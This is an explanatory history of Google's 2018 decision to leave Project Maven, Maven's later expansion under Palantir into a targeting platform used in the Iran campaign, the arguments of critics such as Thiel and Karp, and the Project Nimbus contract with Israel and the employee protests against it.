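# Diane Greene's 2018 Project Maven decision and its use in later debates over military AI

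## What Greene decided in June 2018

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told her staff that Google would not seek another contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to find objects in drone video. Thousands of Google employees had signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen had resigned over it. Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

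People have cited the decision ever since in arguments about military AI. Some take it as proof that tech workers can stop military work. Others take it as proof that Silicon Valley failed the military, or that one company's refusal stops nothing because the Pentagon can find other suppliers. Much of the disagreement is about what happened later, but some is about 2018 itself, because Google gave up less that June than short accounts suggest.

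### The programme and the contract

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, started Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017. Its first task was to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could handle. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, quoted a 2017 Defense Department article in which the department attributed the overload to "the sheer volume of full-motion video data" from counterinsurgency and counterterrorism operations.

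Maven used ordinary computer vision. People label objects such as trucks and people in stored footage, and a model trained on those labels learns to mark similar objects on the screen in new footage. A human analyst then decides what each mark means. The demonstration that persuaded Work was cruder. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that a colleague of Marine colonel Drew Cukor, the project's chief, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one specific object appeared.

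Early versions of Maven's software worked badly. The team had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some use out of it with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong. The programme still spread to over 60 sites during 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan. Several companies, including Microsoft, supplied the programme, so these early results can't be attributed to Google in particular.

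Google joined Project Maven as a subcontractor in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) cites an internal timeline that describes the job as detection, classification and "(limited) tracking" of certain classes of objects. Google's engineers also worked with the military on the user interface. In October 2017 a team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would start testing the product in June 2018. The planners were already considering "more challenging use-cases" raised by the customer, but the timeline as published did not describe them. A year after the story broke, The Intercept (2019) was still asking what Maven's "38 classes of objects" had been.

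The contract was also a way for Greene's division into the market for US government cloud services, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) described Maven as part of her major push to enter that market. The larger opportunity was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. In the leaked emails, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team told colleagues that Maven was "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud, and that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless".

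Accounts of the contract's value differ. Greene told staff at a town hall that it was "only" $9 million. Black's email of September 2017 put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. Black also wrote that, as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept read this as revenue that Google expected, although it is unclear from Black's sentence how much of the money would go to Google. Because the $250 million was a forecast, the $15 million is the better comparison with Greene's figure. A Google Cloud spokesperson declined to discuss the emails, which left the difference between $9 million and $15 million unexplained.

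The same emails show that Google's executives expected the contract to cause trouble. It barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out eventually and wanted Google to announce the contract on its own terms, but Google never did.

### The letter, the town hall and the resignations

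Early in 2018 an employee described Project Maven, without permission, on Google's internal social network, and in March Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public. Kowitt (2019) recounts in *Inside Google's Civil War* that several senior engineers had been objecting internally before most of the company knew about the project. At an all-hands meeting that month, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told her that being able to ask the question was itself a powerful voice. His answer did not satisfy the employees organising against Maven. They made sure someone asked about it every week, and they kept a count of the people who quit.

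Google defended the software by saying that it did nothing offensive. A spokesperson told Gizmodo in March that it "flags images for human review". Critics did not dispute this, but they worried that better detection could make drone strikes more lethal and that Maven might bring further military deals.

They set out their demands in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The text, which TechSparx (2018) reproduced, opens with the line that became its slogan, "Google should not be in the business of war". The signatories described Maven as a "customized AI surveillance engine" that would detect vehicles and other objects and track their movements. They noted Greene's assurance that the technology would not "operate or fly drones", but still demanded that Google cancel Maven and adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

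The letter had more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April, when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on it. By the start of June it had more than 4,000, the number most accounts use, and Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000.

Greene held a town hall in the second week of April. According to sources cited by the defence news site Defense One, whose account Fortune relayed, she said that Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology. Greene promised that Google would not sign up for more work on Maven or anything similar until those principles were in place, which left open the possibility of later contracts. She also said she was sorry that the company had signed the Maven contract without them. Some employees left the meeting still worried about JEDI, which they thought could relate to combat operations.

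In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Their reasons included the ethics of the work and the company's lack of openness about it, and one said they had grown "less and less impressed" with how management treated people's concerns. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, also quit over it and told Kowitt that the project was "such a betrayal". One news report in June put the resignations in the "dozens", but most other outlets repeated Gizmodo's figure. More than 700 academics signed a letter calling on Google to end the contract and commit not to develop military technologies.

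In late May 2018, Pichai told an all-staff meeting that the principles were coming, and Google said they would rule out the use of AI in weaponry, according to New York Times reporting cited by Business Insider. The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May, and Greene spoke to her staff the next morning.

### What Greene told staff on 1 June

Greene announced the decision at "Weather Report", Google Cloud's weekly meeting about its business. Google released no official transcript and declined to comment, so the first accounts all rely on people who attended or knew what was said. *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*, Alba's report, quotes her most fully. "We've always said this was an 18-month contract that we did," Greene said, "so it ends in March of 2019." She added, "And there will be no follow-on to Maven."

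Press reports linked Google's decision not to renew the contract to the backlash against it. Gizmodo, which broke the story, cited three sources as saying Greene had said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Its account survives in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. In the New York Times, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that Google was hoping to head off a rebellion.

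Pichai gave a different account. At a New York Times conference that autumn he said, "We don't run the company by referendum", and explained that in making the decision he had listened to the people who actually work on building AI. The two accounts give the staff revolt very different weight, but they are compatible, since many of the people who build AI at Google may well have been among the protesters. "Greene's decision" is also shorthand, because although Greene announced it and her division held the contract, Pichai spoke of having had a part in it.

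Google would keep working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019 and would then not seek another. The Intercept reported the same day, citing several people with knowledge of the decision, that Google had not promised to stay away from other military contracts involving AI.

Greene confirmed the main points under her own name on 7 June. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) answered the calls for cancellation by writing, "I would like to be unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts." Google would not pursue follow-on contracts for Maven, and was working with the Pentagon to meet its obligations in a way that would suit the customer in the long term. She called the contract "limited", described the work as "low-res object identification" and wrote that its overarching intent had been to save lives. She did not give the backlash as a reason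 for not seeking follow-on contracts. That explanation rests only on the accounts of three people at the meeting, who agreed with one another, and nothing in her statement contradicts it.

### The weapons pledge and its limits

The AI Principles came out the same day. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and then list applications that Google "will not design or deploy". The weapons pledge, one entry on that list, covers weapons and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Other entries exclude surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The list also excludes technology likely to cause overall harm, but Google allowed itself to proceed despite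 a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Immediately below the list, Google gave examples of the military work it meant to continue: cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It added that it would actively look for more ways to help. Greene's post also mentioned productivity tools and "other forms of cloud initiatives." One early article was headlined *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

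The pledge would not obviously have ruled out Maven. A program that marks vehicles in a video for an analyst does not itself injure anyone, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps one allows between the mark on the screen and the missile. Google described the contract as being for non-offensive uses, which would seem to make it permissible, but the employees who wrote to Pichai would have considered it prohibited. They had asked Google to cancel the contract and ban "warfare technology", a term that could cover targeting aids, logistics and much else. Google instead chose not to renew the contract and banned only weapons and things very close to weapons. Most of the activists still saw the outcome as a win, Kowitt reports.

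### After the announcement

Greene spoke publicly about the subject at least once more that month, at a Fortune dinner on 27 June, where she compared technology companies to governments writing constitutions. Kowitt (2018), in *Google's Diane Greene Says Tech Companies Need to Set Boundaries*, quotes her as saying that "you have to talk about what the worst possible use of a technology is" and then decide whether that use is acceptable. That fairly describes what Google had failed to do before it signed the Maven contract, and it fits the regret she had expressed in April.

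Greene left Google Cloud before the contract ended. On 16 November 2018, she announced that she would leave in January and that Thomas Kurian, a former Oracle executive, would succeed her. According to *Google Cloud CEO Diane Greene Is Stepping Down* (Vanian, 2018), she had planned to stay two years but had stayed three, and she wanted to turn to mentoring and education. She remained on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

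Google's separation from Maven was incomplete. Shortly before the contract expired, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Walker stressed that this meant "basic compute service" and not Google's AI products, and wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. The AI Principles left room for this, because one factor Google had promised to weigh was whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing custom solutions, and rented computing power is a general-purpose tool.

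Kraus writes that Google's software supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and that the Maven team then kept using it while another company maintained it. The team stopped using it only when Apple bought that company in early 2020. By then Palantir was already building the platform that would become the centre of the programme.

Later disputes draw on both parts of this record. After Google signed a new AI deal with the Pentagon, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) treated 2018 as the high point of employee power and contrasted it with the staff's weaker position in 2026. The comparison is reasonable, because the Pentagon lost a supplier through the 2018 protest, which also led to a written limit on weapons work that Google removed in February 2025. But a new military contract did not in itself break Google's 2018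 promises. In the email about the handover, Walker had written, "We continue to explore work across the public sector, including the military."

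## Palantir, the defence startups and Maven's growth, 2018 to 2026

Project Maven had never depended on Google alone, and it continued after Google's contract ended in March 2019. ECS Federal, the Virginia company that had hired Google, remained the main support contractor, and Amazon and Microsoft also stayed. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on Maven, lists Amazon, Microsoft, ECS Federal and the defence contractor L3Harris among the companies whose technology went into the later system.

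Two newer companies, Anduril and Palantir, became better known for the work. In March 2019 The Intercept revealed that Anduril, a defence startup founded in 2017 by Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens and others, had joined Maven in 2018. Anduril supplied software that combines readings from many sensors, and hardware for collecting data in the field. In December 2019 Business Insider reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company founded in 2003, had taken over from Google.

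Google had trained models to find objects in video, while Palantir mainly contributed the platform on which military staff see what such models find, so "taken over" describes Palantir's role only loosely. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Palantir as Maven's primary industry partner since shortly after Google withdrew.

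Maven's budget also kept growing. The project received $221 million in fiscal 2020, and congressional negotiators agreed to the Pentagon's request of $250 million for 2021. Google's Aileen Black had forecast the same yearly figure in 2017, but the money went to other companies.

### How the Maven Smart System works

US forces now use Maven through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which covers nearly every step from a sensor detecting an object to a weapon hitting it.

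The system first combines data from drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. The equipment that produces this data uses incompatible formats, and staff once had to consult a separate system for each source, sometimes on paper printouts. Palantir's software converts the data to a common structure and puts it on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

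Computer-vision models then search the imagery, much as Google's models did, and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike.

If a user selects one of these detections, it moves into a queue of possible targets, which staff can approve, reject or prioritise. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this step in public in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes his commentary: "left click, right click, left click. Magically, it becomes a detection."

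Once a target is approved, the software looks for aircraft or other weapons within reach and ranks them by how long each would take to strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. A user picks one and orders the strike, and the system can send the order to the weapon's control system. The same screen then shows video of the result. Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

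Maven added large language models later, beginning with Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. Staff can use them to ask the system questions in ordinary language and to look for patterns across thousands of detections. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's computer-vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

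In the Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, soldiers took 743 minutes to get from finding a target to firing on it. By 2024 the process could take under a minute. An assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Because the unit that had done most to develop the system ran these exercises, and they were not combat, they are better evidence of speed than of judgement in combat.

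A person still approves each target. Cukor had always made that a condition of using AI in war, according to Inside Story's review of Manson's book. But approval has become quicker. One senior targeting officer estimated in 2024 that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. Whether 45 seconds is enough depends on how carefully other people have checked the target first.

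Google defended its work in 2018 by saying that its software only flagged images for human review. That is still a fair description of the detection step, but a flagged image can now lead to a strike order on the same screen. The employees who feared that Maven would lead to more lethal uses were right about the programme's direction, although Google's contract covered only an early part of it.

### Contracts and the two programs of record

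Palantir's first large contract for the system came in May 2024. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the Army had awarded the company $480 million over five years. The contract was meant to take the software from a limited group of testers to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. The $480 million was a ceiling on government spending, which the Pentagon raised a year later to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing expected demand.

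On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the long-term defence budget, so the Pentagon no longer has to find money for it each year. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that the system was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get".

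Some accounts confuse Feinberg's order with Project Maven's move in 2023 to the NGA, where it became a program of record that November. The NGA handled the computer-vision models and other imagery work, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences to Palantir's software. Feinberg's order concerns the Palantir platform and moves responsibility for it to that office. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the NGA referred a question about how the two steps differed to the Pentagon, which declined to answer on security grounds. Manson thought that, on paper, nothing would change for the NGA's Maven, but she intended to check.

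The Pentagon has been no more open about whether it met the September deadline. In late November, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described a directive to make the change. By then the office in charge had become the Super Intelligence Office, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System.

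### Comparing Google's contract with Palantir's

People who argue that Google's refusal achieved nothing often compare the size of its contract with Palantir's. The table shows each contract's total divided evenly over its term.

| Contract | Total | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, as Greene told staff | $9 million | 18 months | $6 million |
| Google, in Black's 2017 email | $15 million | 18 months | $10 million |
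| Palantir, ceiling in May 2024 | $480 million | 5 years | $96 million |
| Palantir, ceiling from May 2025 | about $1.3 billion | about 5 years | about $260 million |

Palantir's current ceiling is 87 times the larger Google figure in total and 26 times as much per year. The sums aren't directly comparable, because Google's figures are what the company expected to be paid, while Palantir's are spending limits that the Pentagon may never reach. Google was also a subcontractor on one part of an experimental project, whereas Palantir is the lead supplier of a finished product used around the world. The ratio gives a sense of Maven's growth, but can't be used to estimate what Google would have earned by staying.

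The five-year, $1.3 billion ceiling may soon be out of date. The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 alone to expand access to the Maven Smart System, according to budget documents described by DefenseScoop (2026), though Congress does not have to approve it. Feinberg has also ordered that future purchases go through the Army's general agreement with Palantir, which has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years.

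In August 2026 Feinberg signed another one-page memo, titled "Funding Palantir", which directed officials to provide up to $243.9 million by the end of March 2027 for the company's work on delays in weapons production. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo*, found that the memo did not identify the products or the budgets that would fund them.

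### Users and the war with Iran

Every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). NATO bought its own version in 2025. The Marine Corps made accounts available to authorised personnel across its units from 1 October 2026, and the Coast Guard has included the system in its plans.

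Totals like these probably overstate how many people rely on Maven. Central Command had about 13,000 accounts in 2024, but only about 2,500 of the account holders logged in at least a few times a week. If the same proportion held in September 2026, Maven would have around 20,000 regular users. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, may well have raised that proportion, since Mazol tied the latest growth to the campaign.

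Stanley told the same conference that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during that campaign, an average of about 340 a day. More than 1,000 of the strikes came in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Neither figure shows how many targets were correctly identified or how many the military would have struck without the software. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft and munitions. Stanley runs the office responsible for Maven, so he has an interest in its success.

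His public demonstration that March also led viewers to conclude, wrongly, that AI was running the war, a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop. The official called the demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial".

### The case against Google

Critics attacked the 2018 decision before these results were known, and many began with China, where Google had announced an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, and added that "indirect" might understate it. Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military and was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruitment and healthcare.

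Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, went further in a July 2019 speech, calling Google's choices "seemingly treasonous". He explained his reasoning the next month in a New York Times essay, *Good for Google, Bad for America*. He argued that even everyday forms of AI, such as computer vision and data analysis, are military technology. He thought work done in Beijing would reach China's army because of the country's policy of merging civilian and military research. He concluded that a company that opened a laboratory there while ending a Pentagon contract was helping China.

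The employees could answer the charge of favouring China, because many of Google's staff were also protesting against its plans there. In November 2018 a group of them published an open letter against Dragonfly, the censored search engine Google was developing for China. They wrote that their opposition was "not about China" and that they objected to technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable anywhere. Thiel's complaint has some force against Google's executives, who had approved both the Beijing centre and Dragonfly, but much less against the people who had pushed them out of Maven.

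Luckey and Stephens were more conciliatory. In an August 2018 Washington Post article, *Silicon Valley should stop ostracizing the military*, they accepted that tech workers wanted to build things that help people. They argued that shunning the armed forces would work against that aim, because better technology could make war less destructive and deter less scrupulous rivals.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has put more weight on who gets to decide. In his 2019 article for the same newspaper, *I'm a tech CEO, and I don't think tech CEOs should be making policy*, he argued that elected governments should decide how the country uses its technology in war, and that a company that withholds its products overrides the voters. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and his co-author Nicholas Zamiska extended this criticism to Silicon Valley as a whole. They argue that the industry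 grew out of government research but its best engineers now spend their careers on consumer apps and advertising, and that the Maven protest showed how far those engineers had drifted from any national purpose.

Google's employees had already partly answered Karp's argument in their 2018 letter to Pichai. They wrote that Google "cannot outsource the moral responsibility of its technologies to third parties", and that Amazon's and Microsoft's involvement did not make the work any less risky for Google. An engineer who declines to build a targeting tool leaves the government free to buy one elsewhere, as it did. Karp's argument works better against a company that controls something the military can't get from anyone else, but Google was one of several suppliers in 2018.

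All four men also had money at stake. Thiel and Karp had built Palantir, Luckey and Stephens Anduril, and Thiel's venture fund was an early investor in Anduril. Their companies stood to gain if the Pentagon came to see Google as unreliable, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. By December 2024 Karp was boasting that Maven had "really changed the history of the world". Lawfare attributed the claim to corporate hyperbole but allowed that it might one day look merely premature.

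### Did Google's exit create the defence startups?

Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI were all in business before Google stepped aside in June 2018, so their rise doesn't fit well with the idea that a new industry emerged to fill the gap. Palantir was 15 years old by then, and Anduril had been operating for a year. Shield AI, which makes drones and the software to fly them, was founded in 2015.

The Pentagon had already set up an office in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from technology companies. In 2016 Palantir won a lawsuit that forced the Army to consider commercial products before paying for a custom-built intelligence system. Maven used flexible contracts that let suppliers keep updating their software, which ordinary weapons purchasing made difficult.

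Anduril's valuation was rising quickly even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, from about $1 billion in 2019 to $4.6 billion in mid-2021. Investors could then see every day in the war what drones and commercial software could do, and by June 2025 Anduril was valued at $30.5 billion. *Headlines*, a newsletter on defence purchasing, put the valuation at $61 billion in mid-2026, with Shield AI at $12.5 billion and Saronic, which builds uncrewed boats, at $9.25 billion. Venture capital firms invested a record $19.8 billion in defence technology in the first quarter of 2026.

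Google's contract, worth $15 million or less, was far too small to have started the boom. Google's exit probably did help the newer companies indirectly, by giving them an example to cite in Washington and to engineers who wanted to do military work. Luckey and Stephens were citing it in a national newspaper within ten weeks. That could have brought some hires and contracts forward, but the boom had several larger causes and would very likely have happened anyway.

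### Did it set the Pentagon back?

When Google left, the Pentagon lost one of the world's leading computer-vision groups while Maven's detection software was still unreliable. The Maven team then had to rely on another company to maintain Google's software, and lost that company too when Apple bought it. Such changes take time and money, and they may have delayed Maven in 2019 and 2020 even though it later succeeded.

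There is less evidence that Maven suffered a lasting setback. Its budget rose through the handover, and during the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2020, the Army fired on a target that Maven had found. In February 2024 the system helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Much of its popularity came from combining data on one screen, which had not been Google's job. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies Maven at Georgetown University, credits its growth partly to its loose structure and doubts that it would have spread so fast if it had been a program of record from the start.

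The Pentagon found other suppliers but has come to depend heavily on one of them, Palantir. By September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Stanley, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Feinberg has asked for a plan that could make Maven part of a single programme linking sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services. The former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Palantir's software the main platform for that programme "would lock them in for a decade".

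## Project Nimbus and the end of Google's weapons pledge, 2019 to 2025

By late 2021 Google was seeking Pentagon cloud work again. Three years earlier it had dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, the cloud contract that had made Maven look valuable to Greene's sales team. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, reported that Google cited its new AI Principles. Google also lacked some of the government certifications the work required.

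The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and planned to replace it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which several companies could share. When the New York Times reported that Google wanted part of it, nearly 1,000 employees voted to have executives explain at a staff meeting what had changed since JEDI. According to NBC DFW's *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*, Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor, answered that Google could help the Pentagon in many areas "with no conflict to Google's AI principles", and mentioned its existing work on detecting cancer and maintaining Air Force planes. He added that no single supplier would have to do everything.

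Kurian's answer fit the AI Principles, which had never excluded military customers. Sharing the contract also let Google turn down particular tasks, though employees would have to trust management to do so.

The Alphabet Workers Union, which had about 800 members, promised a repeat of 2018: "Workers will fight this—& we will win again". Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, thought Google's leaders would be better prepared this time. *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) quotes him as saying that protesters had caught them "flat-footed" in 2018, although Google had more veterans and members of veterans' families than protesters. He turned out to be right, and in December 2022 the Pentagon gave Google a share of the JWCC cloud contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, under a joint ceiling of $9 billion.

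### What Google and Amazon agreed to in Project Nimbus

In April 2021, Google and Amazon beat Microsoft, Oracle and IBM to Project Nimbus, a contract to move much of the Israeli government's computing to the cloud. Israel announced on 24 May that it had signed the deal. *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google* (Scheer, 2021) described it as serving the country's public sector and military. The two companies share about $1.2 billion over an initial seven years, and Israel can extend the contract.

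Under the contract, the companies built data centres in Israel, where government bodies can rent storage, computing power and ready-made AI services. Google's services include face detection, image sorting and object tracking. Its engineers had worked on object tracking for Maven too, but they were building models for one military customer, whereas Israel rents tools that Google sells generally. Under Google's AI Principles, that difference was a reason for leniency.

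The contract leaves the companies little control over who uses these tools. When a reporter asked in May 2021 whether Google and Amazon could shut down their services, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at Israel's Finance Ministry, replied that "according to the tender requirements, the answer is no". Data Center Dynamics, which relayed the exchange, added that the contract bars the companies from refusing particular government bodies. For example, Google could not serve the health ministry but refuse the army.

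In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Israel had sought these terms deliberately. Leaked Finance Ministry documents showed that officials worried employees or shareholders might pressure the companies into cutting Israel off. The contract therefore forbids the companies to suspend service even if Israel breaches their terms of use, and a company that suspended it would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. A ministry analysis listed only three limits on Israel's use of the services: it may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

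The same documents describe a secret warning system. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to disclose the order, the company must send Israel a small payment whose amount identifies the country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Google said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations, but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless, but confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations".

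### Google's account of the contract

Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus is for Israeli ministries that agree to its terms of service, and that the work is "not directed at" secret or highly sensitive computing, or at military tasks connected with weapons or intelligence. Google's standard terms prohibit uses that can cause death or serious harm.

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites a 63-page contract overview on the Israeli government's procurement site. According to the overview, Israel prepared an "adjusted" version of the companies' terms, only that version applies, and the government may use any service in the catalogue. A second document, on outside software sold through Nimbus, rules out restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules. The Finance Ministry treats the adjusted terms as confidential,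 so nobody outside the deal can tell how far they depart from Google's usual ones. Google responded that it had been very clear about the terms and that nothing had changed.

Google's statement and the documents can both be accurate if read strictly, because Google describes what the work is "directed at" and the documents set out what Israel may do with it. But Kent Walker, then Google's president of global affairs, made a broader claim that is hard to reconcile with the contract overview. Asked at a staff meeting in October 2024 how Google kept Nimbus consistent with the AI Principles, he said that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to the company's acceptable use policy and terms of service.

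Israeli security sources told +972 that the army had made extensive use of the infrastructure built under Nimbus. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers for facial recognition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. This is not evidence about Google's services, but Amazon's reply matters for both companies. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. A supplier in that position would struggle to enforce a ban on harmful uses even if its contract contained one.

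### Letters, sit-ins and dismissals

Google employees objected before the companies had started work. In May 2021, during an 11-day war in Gaza, more than 250 of them asked management to end contracts with institutions that supported Israeli violations of Palestinian rights, including the army. That October, in a public letter, hundreds of Google and Amazon workers called on both companies to leave Nimbus (Pachter, 2021, *Google, Amazon workers demand tech giants pull plug on Israel deal*). They withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

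Two outside groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, helped turn the letter into a lasting campaign called No Tech for Apartheid, which more than 200 Google workers eventually joined. In March 2022 Google gave Ariel Koren, a marketing manager and prominent opponent of the contract, 17 days to agree to move to São Paulo or lose her job. She considered this retaliation, but the US labour board dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence, and she resigned that August.

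The protests grew during the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. In March 2024 Google fired a cloud engineer who had shouted at a company event that he refused to build technology "that empowers genocide". On 16 April dozens of employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and occupied Kurian's office. Police arrested nine. Google fired 28 people that week and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. The campaign said some of those fired had taken no part in the sit-ins, which Google denied.

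In a quieter protest, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. They argued that any involvement with militaries or weapons makers conflicted with DeepMind's mission and Google's AI Principles. They asked management to investigate whether militaries were using Google's technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent military use in future. When Time magazine reported on the letter in August, it said the signatories had received no meaningful response.

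### Why Nimbus survived

The difference from 2018 is partly contractual. Google was able to leave Maven without penalty by letting its contract expire. The first term of Nimbus runs until 2028, and leaving early would breach the contract.

But Google chose to accept those terms. In December 2020 one of its lawyers, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". In the email, which The Intercept obtained, he noted that Israel could impose changes unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue over breaches of the permitted uses. The executives bid anyway, two and a half years after Maven. Google also did not promise in 2024 to leave when the first term ended, as Greene had done with Maven in 2018, although nothing in the reported terms would have prevented it.

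Management had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2018 Brin had praised an employee for being able to ask a hostile question, and Greene had apologised at a town hall. After the 2024 sit-ins, Pichai told staff that the office was no place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. The comparison is imperfect because occupying an executive's office is more disruptive than signing a letter, but the letters that preceded the sit-ins had not changed Google's position either.

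Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, blames layoffs and tighter control of internal communication. She told Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan that Google learnt from Maven to close many mailing lists and its internal social network, which had helped employees organise. Layoffs probably discouraged some people after Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, but they can't explain why the 2021 letters failed, because technology companies were hiring rapidly that year.

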